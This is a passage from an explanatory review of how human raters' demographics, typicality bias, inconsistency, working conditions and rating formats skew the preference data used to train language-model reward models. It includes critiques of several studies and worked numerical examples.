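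The second paper also reports the raters' reasons. General raters mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a text was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The two groups may therefore have judged different qualities as "writing quality". If so, a more specific question could have narrowed the gap without changing the raters. The groups also differed in ways other than training. The experts were mostly aged 25 to 35, all lived in the US, and had written the competing excerpts themselves.

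### A taste for certain words

Words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts after chatbots became popular. Some commentators blamed the raters. AI companies often hire them in African and Asian countries, and the words might be more common in the English spoken there. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters from such countries prefer text containing such words.

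They first looked for words that preference training might have promoted. They cut 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, continue from the first half. The base version had only been trained to predict text. The instruct version had also gone through instruction tuning, safety training and DPO. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the instruct version's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of these more often than the human authors had.

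This comparison suggests that preference training is a possible cause but doesn't prove it, because the two versions differ in other ways too. Some of the words are also on the list only because of which abstracts were sampled. "Radar", for example, is there because several abstracts were about radar and the instruct version stayed on topic.

Juzek and Ward then built pairs of texts to test the preference directly. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had the instruct version write 500 new abstracts from each set. They kept those of 90 to 110 words and dropped any that contained notorious words such as "delve". They scored each remaining abstract by how many of the promoted words it used, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more steeply. For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest, then used the 30 pairs with the widest differences.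 These pairs are only approximate counterfactuals, because the two abstracts match in length and topic but may differ in sentence structure or other features of style as well as in the promoted words.

The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, with an average age of 30. They asked each person to judge 20 pairs of texts. They then excluded nearly 47% of the participants: 158 failed the attention checks, 11 completed too few items and 18 answered too quickly to have read the texts. In 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings, the rater chose the version with more of the promoted words.

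The evidence for this preference is weaker than it first appears. The preference is significant (p < 0.01) in a test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, but the ratings came from about 210 people, who gave roughly 19 each, on only 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and reported a test statistic of z = 33.2. That statistic compares the preference with 0%, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. The model's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. If people had no preference, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about one time in eight.

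A leaning this size would still matter if it were real, because ideal training at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the favoured version by almost seven.

The experiment can't show whether raters' backgrounds caused the preference, because it had no comparison group. If Americans who judged the same 30 pairs also chose the wordier style 52% of the time, both groups would share the preference, and recruiting in other countries would not remove it. If they chose it 48% of the time, the choice of country would determine which style is rewarded. Juzek and Ward say that age, region, dialect and the task itself could each explain their result. A hurried rater in any country might treat certain words as a sign of quality.

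An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt the regional explanation. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, recruited 201 people from India and analysed 607 ratings of pairs of abstracts with and without such words. They found no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants tended to choose the other version, possibly because they had learned to associate the word with AI. They also searched a collection of regional varieties of English and found no evidence that the words were especially common in any of them, although the samples were small. The 2025 experiment hints at a similar backlash. Raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs, though the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards.

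The Indian and African results don't show that the two populations have different tastes, because the experiments used different methods. In the Indian experiment, the researchers told ChatGPT to include particular words, which may have made the text awkward. They changed this method for the later African experiment.

### A preference for the familiar

Some biases may have little to do with a rater's background. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes that people generally have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar, probable text over equally good but less common text. It draws on psychology, where people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge easy-to-process text as truer and better.

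The paper measures familiarity by the probability that a base model gives to an answer, since such a model has learned which text is common. It then treats the reward as the sum of true quality and a bonus for familiarity:

reward(answer) = quality(answer) + α × log π₀(answer),

where π₀ is the base model's probability and α is the strength of the bias. Suppose that preference training starts from this same base model. The optimal policy is proportional to π₀(answer) × exp(reward/β), as explained earlier. Putting the biased reward into that formula produces an extra factor of

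exp[(α/β) × log π₀(answer)] = π₀(answer)^(α/β),

and multiplying this by the π₀ already in the formula gives

π*(answer) ∝ π₀(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(answer)/β).

Training therefore raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When two answers are equally good, the quality term cancels and only the power changes the split between them. Suppose the base model would write one of two equally good openings for a poem 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the split becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69:31. If α is five times β, the power is 6, and the less common opening falls from 40% to about 8%, even though raters' only objection to it is that it is less familiar.

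This mechanism matters most for subjective tasks, where many answers can be about equally good. When a model is asked for a joke, a small bonus for familiarity can decide which one it tells. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so a strong quality term will outweigh that bonus.

The researchers tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score. The result held, with a somewhat smaller α, when the researchers used all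 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

These estimates need rescaling before they go into the formula for the optimal policy, because the test used the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, the power is then about 1.06, and a 60:40 split becomes 61:39. At β = 0.01, the power is 1.57 and the split becomes 65:35. If the same coefficient held for a joke of 20 tokens, the split would be 63:37 at β = 0.1 and 83:17 at β = 0.01. By this estimate, typicality bias is modest for most long answers and potentially severe for short ones under weak KL penalties.

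α may also partly reflect quality rather than a bias towards familiarity. Two answers can be equally correct, but the more typical one may be better organised or easier to read, and raters who prefer it for those reasons are not showing that bias. The problem is worse in the paper's second test, where the researchers did not match the answers for quality at all. In that test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52–62% of pairs from four preference datasets. Two of the datasets also relied wholly or partly on model raters, so those results do not reflect human taste alone.

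Typicality bias is unlikely to explain all the sameness of model output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares how often two answers to the same prompt match, for models and for people. On survey questions, three of four instruction-tuned models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, but the fourth did not fit this pattern. On coding problems, some models were more varied than people. The paper also cites research in which some model families lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, where they imitate example answers, before any preference training. However, it lists typicality bias among the causes that persist as preference data accumulates, as the definition of bias used here requires.

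The HelpSteer test estimates one α for the whole pool of raters, so it doesn't show that everyone has the bias to the same degree. The creative-writing experiment suggests that α might vary. Experts rejected clichéd, recognisably artificial prose that general raters accepted or even liked, so trained writers may have an α near zero or below it. This is a conjecture, because a detector's score is not the same as a base model's probability. If it is right, a developer could weaken typicality bias by hiring different raters, and the bias would be less universal than the psychology implies.

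### How well do demographics predict a rating?

The main objection to group-based explanations is that demographics predict very little about how a rater will judge a particular text. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets of texts rated for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The combined data contains 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 raters and records each rater's age, gender, race and education.

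The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics, ID number, or both. On new texts rated by people from the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and ID numbers improved them far more. Combining the two was no better than using ID numbers alone.

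When the test used raters the model had never seen, adding their age, gender, race and education barely improved its predictions over using the text alone. If the model had learned how older women or college graduates judge politeness, that knowledge should have carried over to new people. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier improvement came mainly from raters with a unique combination of attributes. The model had used these combinations to identify individual raters and learn their habits, and had learned little about groups.

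This is good evidence against treating people as interchangeable members of a demographic category, but it does not show that group averages are equal. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and members of one choose rhymed poems 55% of the time while members of the other choose them 45% of the time. Knowing a rater's group lets someone predict a choice correctly only 55% of the time, and group membership explains just 1% of the variance in choices. Yet a developer who hires only from the first group will record a score gap of 0.20, when the correct gap for the population is zero. At β = 0.1, ideal training would turn an even split between rhymed and unrhymed poems into 88% rhymed. A lopsided pool can therefore be harmful even if demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge, as Prolific estimates.

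The experiment's measure of success could also miss such shifts. Orlikowski and colleagues scored whether the model predicted the exact label a person chose. If 70% of one group and 60% of another call a comment inoffensive, the best single guess is "inoffensive" for both, so knowing the group doesn't improve the guess even though the groups differ by ten percentage points.

None of this proves that large differences in averages exist. Orlikowski and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found demographic effects and others that found no relevant association. The effects seem strongest when the content concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. The five tasks did not include judging stories, jokes or pictures, so they provide little direct evidence about creative work.

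The usual demographic categories may be the wrong ones for questions of taste. A pool of raters can match the census on age, gender, race and education and still contain almost nobody who reads literary fiction. All the general raters in the creative-writing experiment had been to college, so a question about education level would have put them close to the experts. It would not have captured training in writing, the one difference that accompanied a reversal of the result.

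Small rater pools also look riskier given the finding that individuals differ much more than groups. Suppose each person has a stable probability of choosing the rhymed poem, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people. The average of 20 randomly chosen raters will typically differ from the population's average by about 3 points, enough to create a score gap of roughly 0.13 where none should exist. More ratings from the same 20 people would not reduce that error, and balancing the 20 by age and gender would barely help. With 1,000 raters who contribute equally, the typical error falls to about half a point. In a dataset where about 20 people supplied most of the judgements, as in Anthropic's early work, which individuals took part could matter more than which groups they belonged to.

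## The view that many ratings are not settled preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rating may reflect no preference at all, or one the rater has just formed. Developers who collect ratings normally assume that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that averaging over many raters removes the remaining noise. The paper challenges the first two assumptions and argues that developers should check whether ratings reflect settled preferences before deciding how to combine them.

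They accept that the usual assumptions work reasonably well when raters agree on what they are judging, their views persist over time, and the rating form records those views without distorting them. All three conditions plausibly hold when raters compare a clear answer with a garbled one, but any of them could fail when raters choose between two competent elegies.

### No opinion, a new opinion, or a different question

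A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who holds no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared answers that the same people had given to the same survey questions months apart. On several issues the answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to be replying at random. Survey researchers have since suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In PRISM, one participant scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

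People can also construct a preference on the spot, often from whatever considerations come to mind, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995. The result can then depend on how they are asked. Some people choose A over B directly but give B the higher score when they rate each separately. Another PRISM participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which impression came first. Such a rating still carries some information about what the rater cares about.

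Finally, raters may hold firm preferences but understand the question differently. Suppose a user has just lost a job, and raters must pick the most helpful reply. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks an explanation of unemployment benefits. Another takes it to mean comforting and picks the warmest reply. A third wants a list of things to do this week. Each might make the same choice again next month, but the average of their choices does not measure any one of these qualities. The expert and general raters in the previous section may likewise have understood "writing quality" differently.

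Non-attitudes do harm when something other than chance decides the answer. If raters without a preference pick whichever reply appears first, and the software randomises the order, their choices only shrink the score gap, like the careless clicks described earlier. Randomising the order doesn't help if they pick the longer reply. Suppose 40% of ratings come from raters without a preference who choose the longer reply 70% of the time, and everyone else splits evenly. The longer reply then wins 58% of comparisons, a score gap of 0.32, although nobody holds a considered preference for length.

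*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice is reversed. Fifty people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF. On 200 trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. They did not object in 91% of these trials. One participant praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

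The experiment is evidence that a rater's written explanation can't establish whether the choice reflected a settled preference. It does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the participants could no longer see both answers, and some may have forgotten the wording or gone along with an apparent mistake. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire afterwards.

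### Repeating, rewording and reversing

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a rater's judgement stays the same under changes that should not affect it. A developer can show the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, or reverse the order of the two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a changed answer on a repeated item as a sign of a non-attitude, sensitivity to wording as a sign of a constructed preference, and sensitivity to order as a sign that the rater took a shortcut. Another check is to compare a rater's answers to different items about the same value. None of these checks detects a rater who consistently misunderstands "helpful". Detecting that requires the statistical tests covered in the section on audits.

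The cheapest way to test whether raters' choices are stable is to repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15–20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify people who answer almost at random but not to rank the rest. A rater who would repeat 68% of choices in the long run will typically score between 58% and 78% on 20 repeats.

That 68% comes from a small test of the kind of comparison used to train reward models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer in 51. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, but that difference could be due to chance because there were so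 few comparisons.

A repeat rate of 68% has more than one explanation. If some choices are stable and the rest are coin flips, 36% are stable, because 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. But if every rater has an 80% chance of picking their favoured answer each time, the expected rate is also 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Most choices are non-attitudes in the first case, but none are in the second. (Both calculations ignore the "about the same" option, which raters could also choose on the repeat.) Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. A repeat test alone can't identify such raters, so the checks also need to include rewording and a judgement about the content.

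### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had word-for-word identical answers, and in the others the person may have had a good reason to score them differently. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of similar pairs, the rate rose from 20% to 55%, so it depends heavily on which pairs are compared.

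The researchers then classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be mistakes, such as a high score for a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and one to be a real but unsettled view. These labels are interpretations based largely on content. For example, the researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about them.

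Eighteen of the 44 cases involved subjective tasks, meaning opinions, values or requests to produce something. None of these counted as a non-attitude, and 13 counted as constructed preferences. For example, one person asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, received advice on writing a cookbook, and scored it 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. This small sample suggests that ratings of creative work are inconsistent mainly because raters' criteria shift, not because raters lack an opinion. It cannot show how common such inconsistency is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings.

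The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on seven pairs of similar requests. In 36% of 673 comparisons, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. But four of the pairs differed in substance, so some of these gaps were appropriate. For the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

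Comparing average scores helps separate random changes from shared ones. For two equivalent questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average moved by only one point because the changes nearly cancelled. For the reactor requests, the average fell from 80 to 65. Only the reactor result looks like a bias as defined here, because adding more raters would not remove it. This interpretation depends on one researcher's judgment that the two requests were equally dangerous.

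### What happened when the researchers filtered raters

To see whether inconsistency affects overall verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores.

The random sets contain as many scores as the theme does. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores requests on one theme more alike than a random selection of requests. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio and treated the lower half as more reliable. This half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65, so raters who were less consistent by this measure tended to be more lenient.

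They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and labelling the request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by about 13 points.

The 13 points and the 18.6% probably both overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, so if the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The paper's detailed results list 17 flipped labels when panels came only from the more consistent half and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Those 17 are 11% of the 150 requests, and the combined 28 are 18.7%, so the 18.6% may count both comparisons. The paper also does not report how many labels would flip if a random half of the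 raters were removed.

A more serious problem is that the ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary across different requests, not whether the rater changes their mind about the same one. Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater might score requests on every theme from 10 to 90, depending on how dangerous each one is. That rater's ratio would be about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A rater who gives every privacy request 60 and every self-harm request 95, regardless of what it asks for, would have a ratio of 0 and appear perfectly consistent.

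In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes also account for about half of the ratio's variance, and differences between raters for about a tenth. Strict raters may also have low ratios because their scores bunch together near 100. The result shows that strict and lenient raters spread their scores differently, but not that lenient raters have less genuine preferences.

### Who a filter removes

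One objection to filtering is that it may exclude particular groups, but Ghafouri and colleagues' filter probably does not remove many more members of one demographic group than of another. They tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion or psychological traits predicted the ratio, and found no moderate or large effects among 97 raters.

The filter removes people by opinion, because those with high ratios tend to see less harm. Demographic checks would be unlikely to reveal this. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave somewhat lower harm scores, but rater traits explained only about 2% of the variance, so the demographics of the stricter half could still match the census. If the target population includes lenient people, the filter introduces a bias.

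Filtering can also remove raters who are truly torn. Suppose 30 people in 100 always choose a rhymed poem, 20 always choose an unrhymed one, and 50 are torn and choose the rhymed one 40% of the time, so the overall vote is evenly split. The torn raters repeat their choice only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. If a developer removes them for inconsistency, rhyme wins 60% of the remaining votes, which produces a score gap of 0.41 when the correct gap is zero.

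Ghafouri and colleagues partly allow for this. They recommend excluding responses that fail every check and giving less weight to partly consistent ones, but they say nobody yet knows whether either step improves a reward model. Lower weights would reduce the distortion in the poetry example but not eliminate it.

They also recommend letting raters say they are unsure, which avoids some of the problem without excluding any raters. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* called the two answers "about the same" in 18% of 821 judgements. A form that required a choice would have recorded all of those judgements as preferences.

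### When working conditions shift judgements together

Repeat tests can miss a change in a rater that lasts through both sessions. Strain may cause such a change, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call rater state shift. A rater might encounter disturbing material in the preference task, or arrive strained after labelling violent content for another project. Raters with the same employer, schedule and material could shift in the same direction, so high inter-rater agreement would not rule out the problem.

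The paper predicts that raters under sustained strain will increasingly prefer replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. A model trained on such ratings should show this style mainly when users are grieving, lonely or in crisis. If a developer had simply trained the model to sound warm, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would expect similar warmth on every kind of prompt. This contrast is only a rough guide, because a developer could also choose to make a model warmer with distressed users.

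This view is still a hypothesis, though it comes with a test plan. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records that AI companies do not publish.

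The proposed pilot would instead use an open language model, Tülu 3 8B. It would give 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral, to three successive training stages of the model and measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings. But GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the new comparisons used in the model's preference training. The pilot can therefore test whether the measurements work, and perhaps whether a model rater passes on an emotional style, but not whether strain changes human judgement. To test that, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled experiments that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review because of the risk to participants.

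### What a rating is for

Whether an unstable or unusual rating is a defect depends on why the designers asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, as a representative panel whose decision counts because of who its members are.

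One of Coyne's examples is whether it is offensive for a model to repeat offensive words from a popular song. The designers might think it is, while 60 people in a representative panel of 100 find it acceptable.

If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement, the 60 raters are wrong. The designers can retrain, overrule or replace them, and a reward signal that permits the lyrics is biased. OpenAI took roughly this approach with InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

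If the ratings are evidence of community standards, the 60:40 split is the finding. Replacing raters who disagree with the designers would bias it, as would recording only the majority's answer. Coyne recommends treating offensiveness ratings this way. Low agreement between raters doesn't indicate poor quality here, because the community itself disagrees.

If the panel has authority, its decision settles the matter, and there is no earlier correct answer that it could get wrong. Bias would come from an unfair procedure, such as one that uses an unrepresentative panel or lets designers overrule results they dislike. Whether the majority should decide or the minority should have some protection is then a question of fairness, which no one can answer by looking at the ratings.

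These purposes also call for different responses to a rater who finds the lyrics acceptable on Monday and offensive on Thursday. If raters are supposed to apply a fixed company policy, at least one answer is wrong, which is a reason to retrain or remove the rater. If the ratings are evidence of what the community thinks, the change may accurately show that some people are undecided, and deleting it would make public opinion look firmer than it is. If the raters have authority to decide, the vote could still count, just as an election counts the votes of people who might have chosen differently a week later, although a panel that mostly guessed would have a weak claim to that authority.

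Developers often don't say what ratings are for. Coyne points out that an instruction to judge whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't tell raters whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own views. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters often disagree. Coyne would use separate procedures for different qualities and usually let designers decide matters of style, such as whether a model sounds excited or neutral. That is reasonable for a product's tone, but less convincing for a poem or joke a user requests, where the user's taste seems to matter more than the designers'.

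## The view that bias comes from how ratings are scored

Even stable opinions from the right people can produce different rewards, depending on how a developer records and combines them. Suppose 100 readers have settled views on two poems. Sixty slightly prefer poem A and would score it 6 out of 10, against 5 for poem B. The other 40 strongly prefer B and would score it 9, against 2 for A. The winner depends on what the developer asks them to do:

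| Task | Poem A | Poem B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better poem | 60% of choices | 40% of choices | A |
| Score each poem from 0 to 10 | 4.4 on average | 6.6 on average | B |
| Give a thumbs-up to any poem worth at least 5 | 60% approve | 100% approve | B |
| Give a thumbs-up to any poem worth at least 6 | 60% approve | 40% approve | A |

Adding more readers like these would not change any row. The average scores are misleading if the developer wants the poem that most readers prefer, and the pairwise choices are misleading if the developer wants the poem with the higher average value. Training enlarges the difference. At β = 0.1, a model that produced the two poems equally often would produce poem A 98% of the time after ideal training on the 60:40 vote.

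### What each format records

A pairwise choice records which of two answers a rater prefers. Raters don't have to agree on what a score of 7 means, but the choice doesn't show how far apart the answers are or whether either is any good. A rating scale can show both, but one person's 7 may be another's 5, and two answers often get the same score. A thumbs-up takes a single tap, so a company can collect many of them from its users. It shows only that an answer passed the user's own threshold, and *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a thumbs-up can mean something different to each person. In the table, moving the threshold by one point reverses the result.

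*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared scores with pairwise choices as ways of judging art. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings. They scored every painting in their genre from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared 612 pairs of paintings on each quality. The researchers then ranked the paintings separately for each expert and format. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from choices (0.795, where 1 means identical rankings) than from scores (0.697). The advantage of choices tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

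Each expert made about 12 comparisons for every score, and scoring 50 paintings on a five-point scale inevitably produces many ties. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal. But closer agreement does not prove that the comparisons better reflected what the experts valued.

The choices also had no fixed scale, so they could not show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. The researchers set a scale using reference paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. This reduced the average difference between two statistical methods for turning choices into scores from 0.28 to 0.16 points on the five-point scale.

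Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer, and not just which one they prefer, does not always help. *When Less Is More* (2025) reports that binary choices can recover a ranking better than graded comparisons.

### Experiments that changed the format

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for the same answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open model, then converted the scores into choices. The two formats disagreed in about 59% of 500 human comparisons, usually because one gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which both gave a winner.

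Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the mismatch between scores and choices. Bansal and colleagues also compared one rater's pairwise choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63% between scores and choices under the same rule, so changing the format affected the results about as much as changing the rater.

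The rating format also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on pairwise choices, both from GPT-3.5 rather than people. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, and human raters judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When the raters made pairwise choices, the choice-based reward model improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-based one by 5.3. When the raters scored each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

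The order reversed, but a difference of 0.7 points on 553 prompts is well within sampling error. The experiment supports only the claim that a six-point lead under one format disappeared under the other.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) provide better evidence that the scoring method can change which model wins. They asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, although no money changed hands. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts. Raters compared the answers to each prompt, said how much they would pay, and finally chose the model they preferred overall.

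With three pairwise choices, DPO favours the model that wins at least two prompts. The researchers' payment-based version, which fits the score gap to the amount offered, favours the model with the larger total. The two methods favoured different models in 48 of the 401 cases. In those 48, the rater considered the payment method's pick at least as good as the alternative 44 times and DPO's pick 16 times, with both picks counted when the rater was indifferent. Across all 401 cases, the payment method's pick met this standard 90.3% of the time and DPO's 83.3%.

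This is direct evidence that counting wins can select a model that the same person likes less. However, raters who had just put a price on each difference may have been more likely to add up those prices when they judged the models overall, which would favour the payment method.

The researchers also collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers and trained a model on them. On held-out pairs, it favoured the preferred answer barely more often than a model trained with DPO (51.6% against 51.1%). The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when they gave more weight to pairs with larger amounts. But on pairs that a model rater classified as differing in style, the DPO model did better, with 66.7% against 55.6%. Whitfill and Slocum regard stylistic improvements as less important, which is reasonable for medical advice, but style may be most of what a reader wants from a poem or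 a joke.

### What a vote count hides

Bradley–Terry infers how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they choose it. Whitfill and Slocum give an example of how this can fail. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. Both votes are close to 100%, so the formula gives the two improvements about equal weight.

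Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and mildly prefer other content, but the poorer minority need the information to see how they could afford college. Training on the majority's choices removes the information, which slightly helps most users and badly harms the rest.

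They prove that when raters differ in ways the reward model cannot see, and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others on offer. With two poems, the one with more votes comes first. A third poem can change the order of the first two. Suppose 60 readers rank three poems A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A:

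- A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, an average of 60%.
- B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, an average of 70%.
- C beats A in 40% and B in none, an average of 20%.

The reward model now ranks B first, although 60 of 100 readers prefer A to B. No reader has changed their mind, and the developer has only added a poem that everyone likes less than B. The result therefore depends on both the scoring rule and the set of candidate poems.

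Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer, though, the pairwise ranking will generally match the ranking by average value. The two rankings are most likely to differ when one answer divides people much more than another, as an experimental poem might.

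Another weakness of the 60:40 example is that it assumes the 60 readers choose A every time, even though they prefer it only slightly. If they chose A only 55% of the time, and the other 40 chose B 95% of the time, A would win just 35% of comparisons. Pairwise scoring would then rank B first, in line with the averages. Inconsistent choices can therefore carry information about how strong a preference is. A developer who asked each reader many times and kept only their usual answer would lose that information and rank A first again.

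Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this kind of information can help. They assume each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, so stronger preferences produce more consistent choices. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a training method achieves, in the population where this ratio is highest.

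If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

where s measures how consistently users choose the answer they value more. At s = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and the formula gives 2.5. Even the best method can then end up with only about 40% of the achievable average value. RLHF and DPO have worse guarantees, especially once training limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the theoretical limit. It looks for the policy whose worst result against any other permitted policy is as good as possible.

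These figures are for populations chosen to make the methods fail. They show that pairwise training does not guarantee high average value, but they do not measure how far a typical chatbot falls short.

### Comparing strength between people

A developer who ranks B above A by average value has to assume that points mean the same thing to different readers. The 40 readers who prefer B rate it 7 points above A, and the 60 who prefer A rate it 1 point above B. B has the higher average as long as a point from the 40 is worth more than about a fifth of a point from the 60. That seems likely, but the developer cannot prove it from the scores, because some people use the ends of a scale more freely.

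Whitfill and Slocum use money as a common unit and assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a rater, however much the rater has already offered. To make raters comparable, they divide each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. They avoid the hardest part of the problem by treating the data as evidence about a single preference, the developer's, rather than as a sum of different people's interests.

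Rescaling gives a rater who cares little about any of the answers as much influence as one who cares a great deal. In the poetry example, if each reader had scored only these two poems, dividing by the spread of that reader's scores would make every gap the same size. A would win again, and the developer would lose the information they wanted from the scores.

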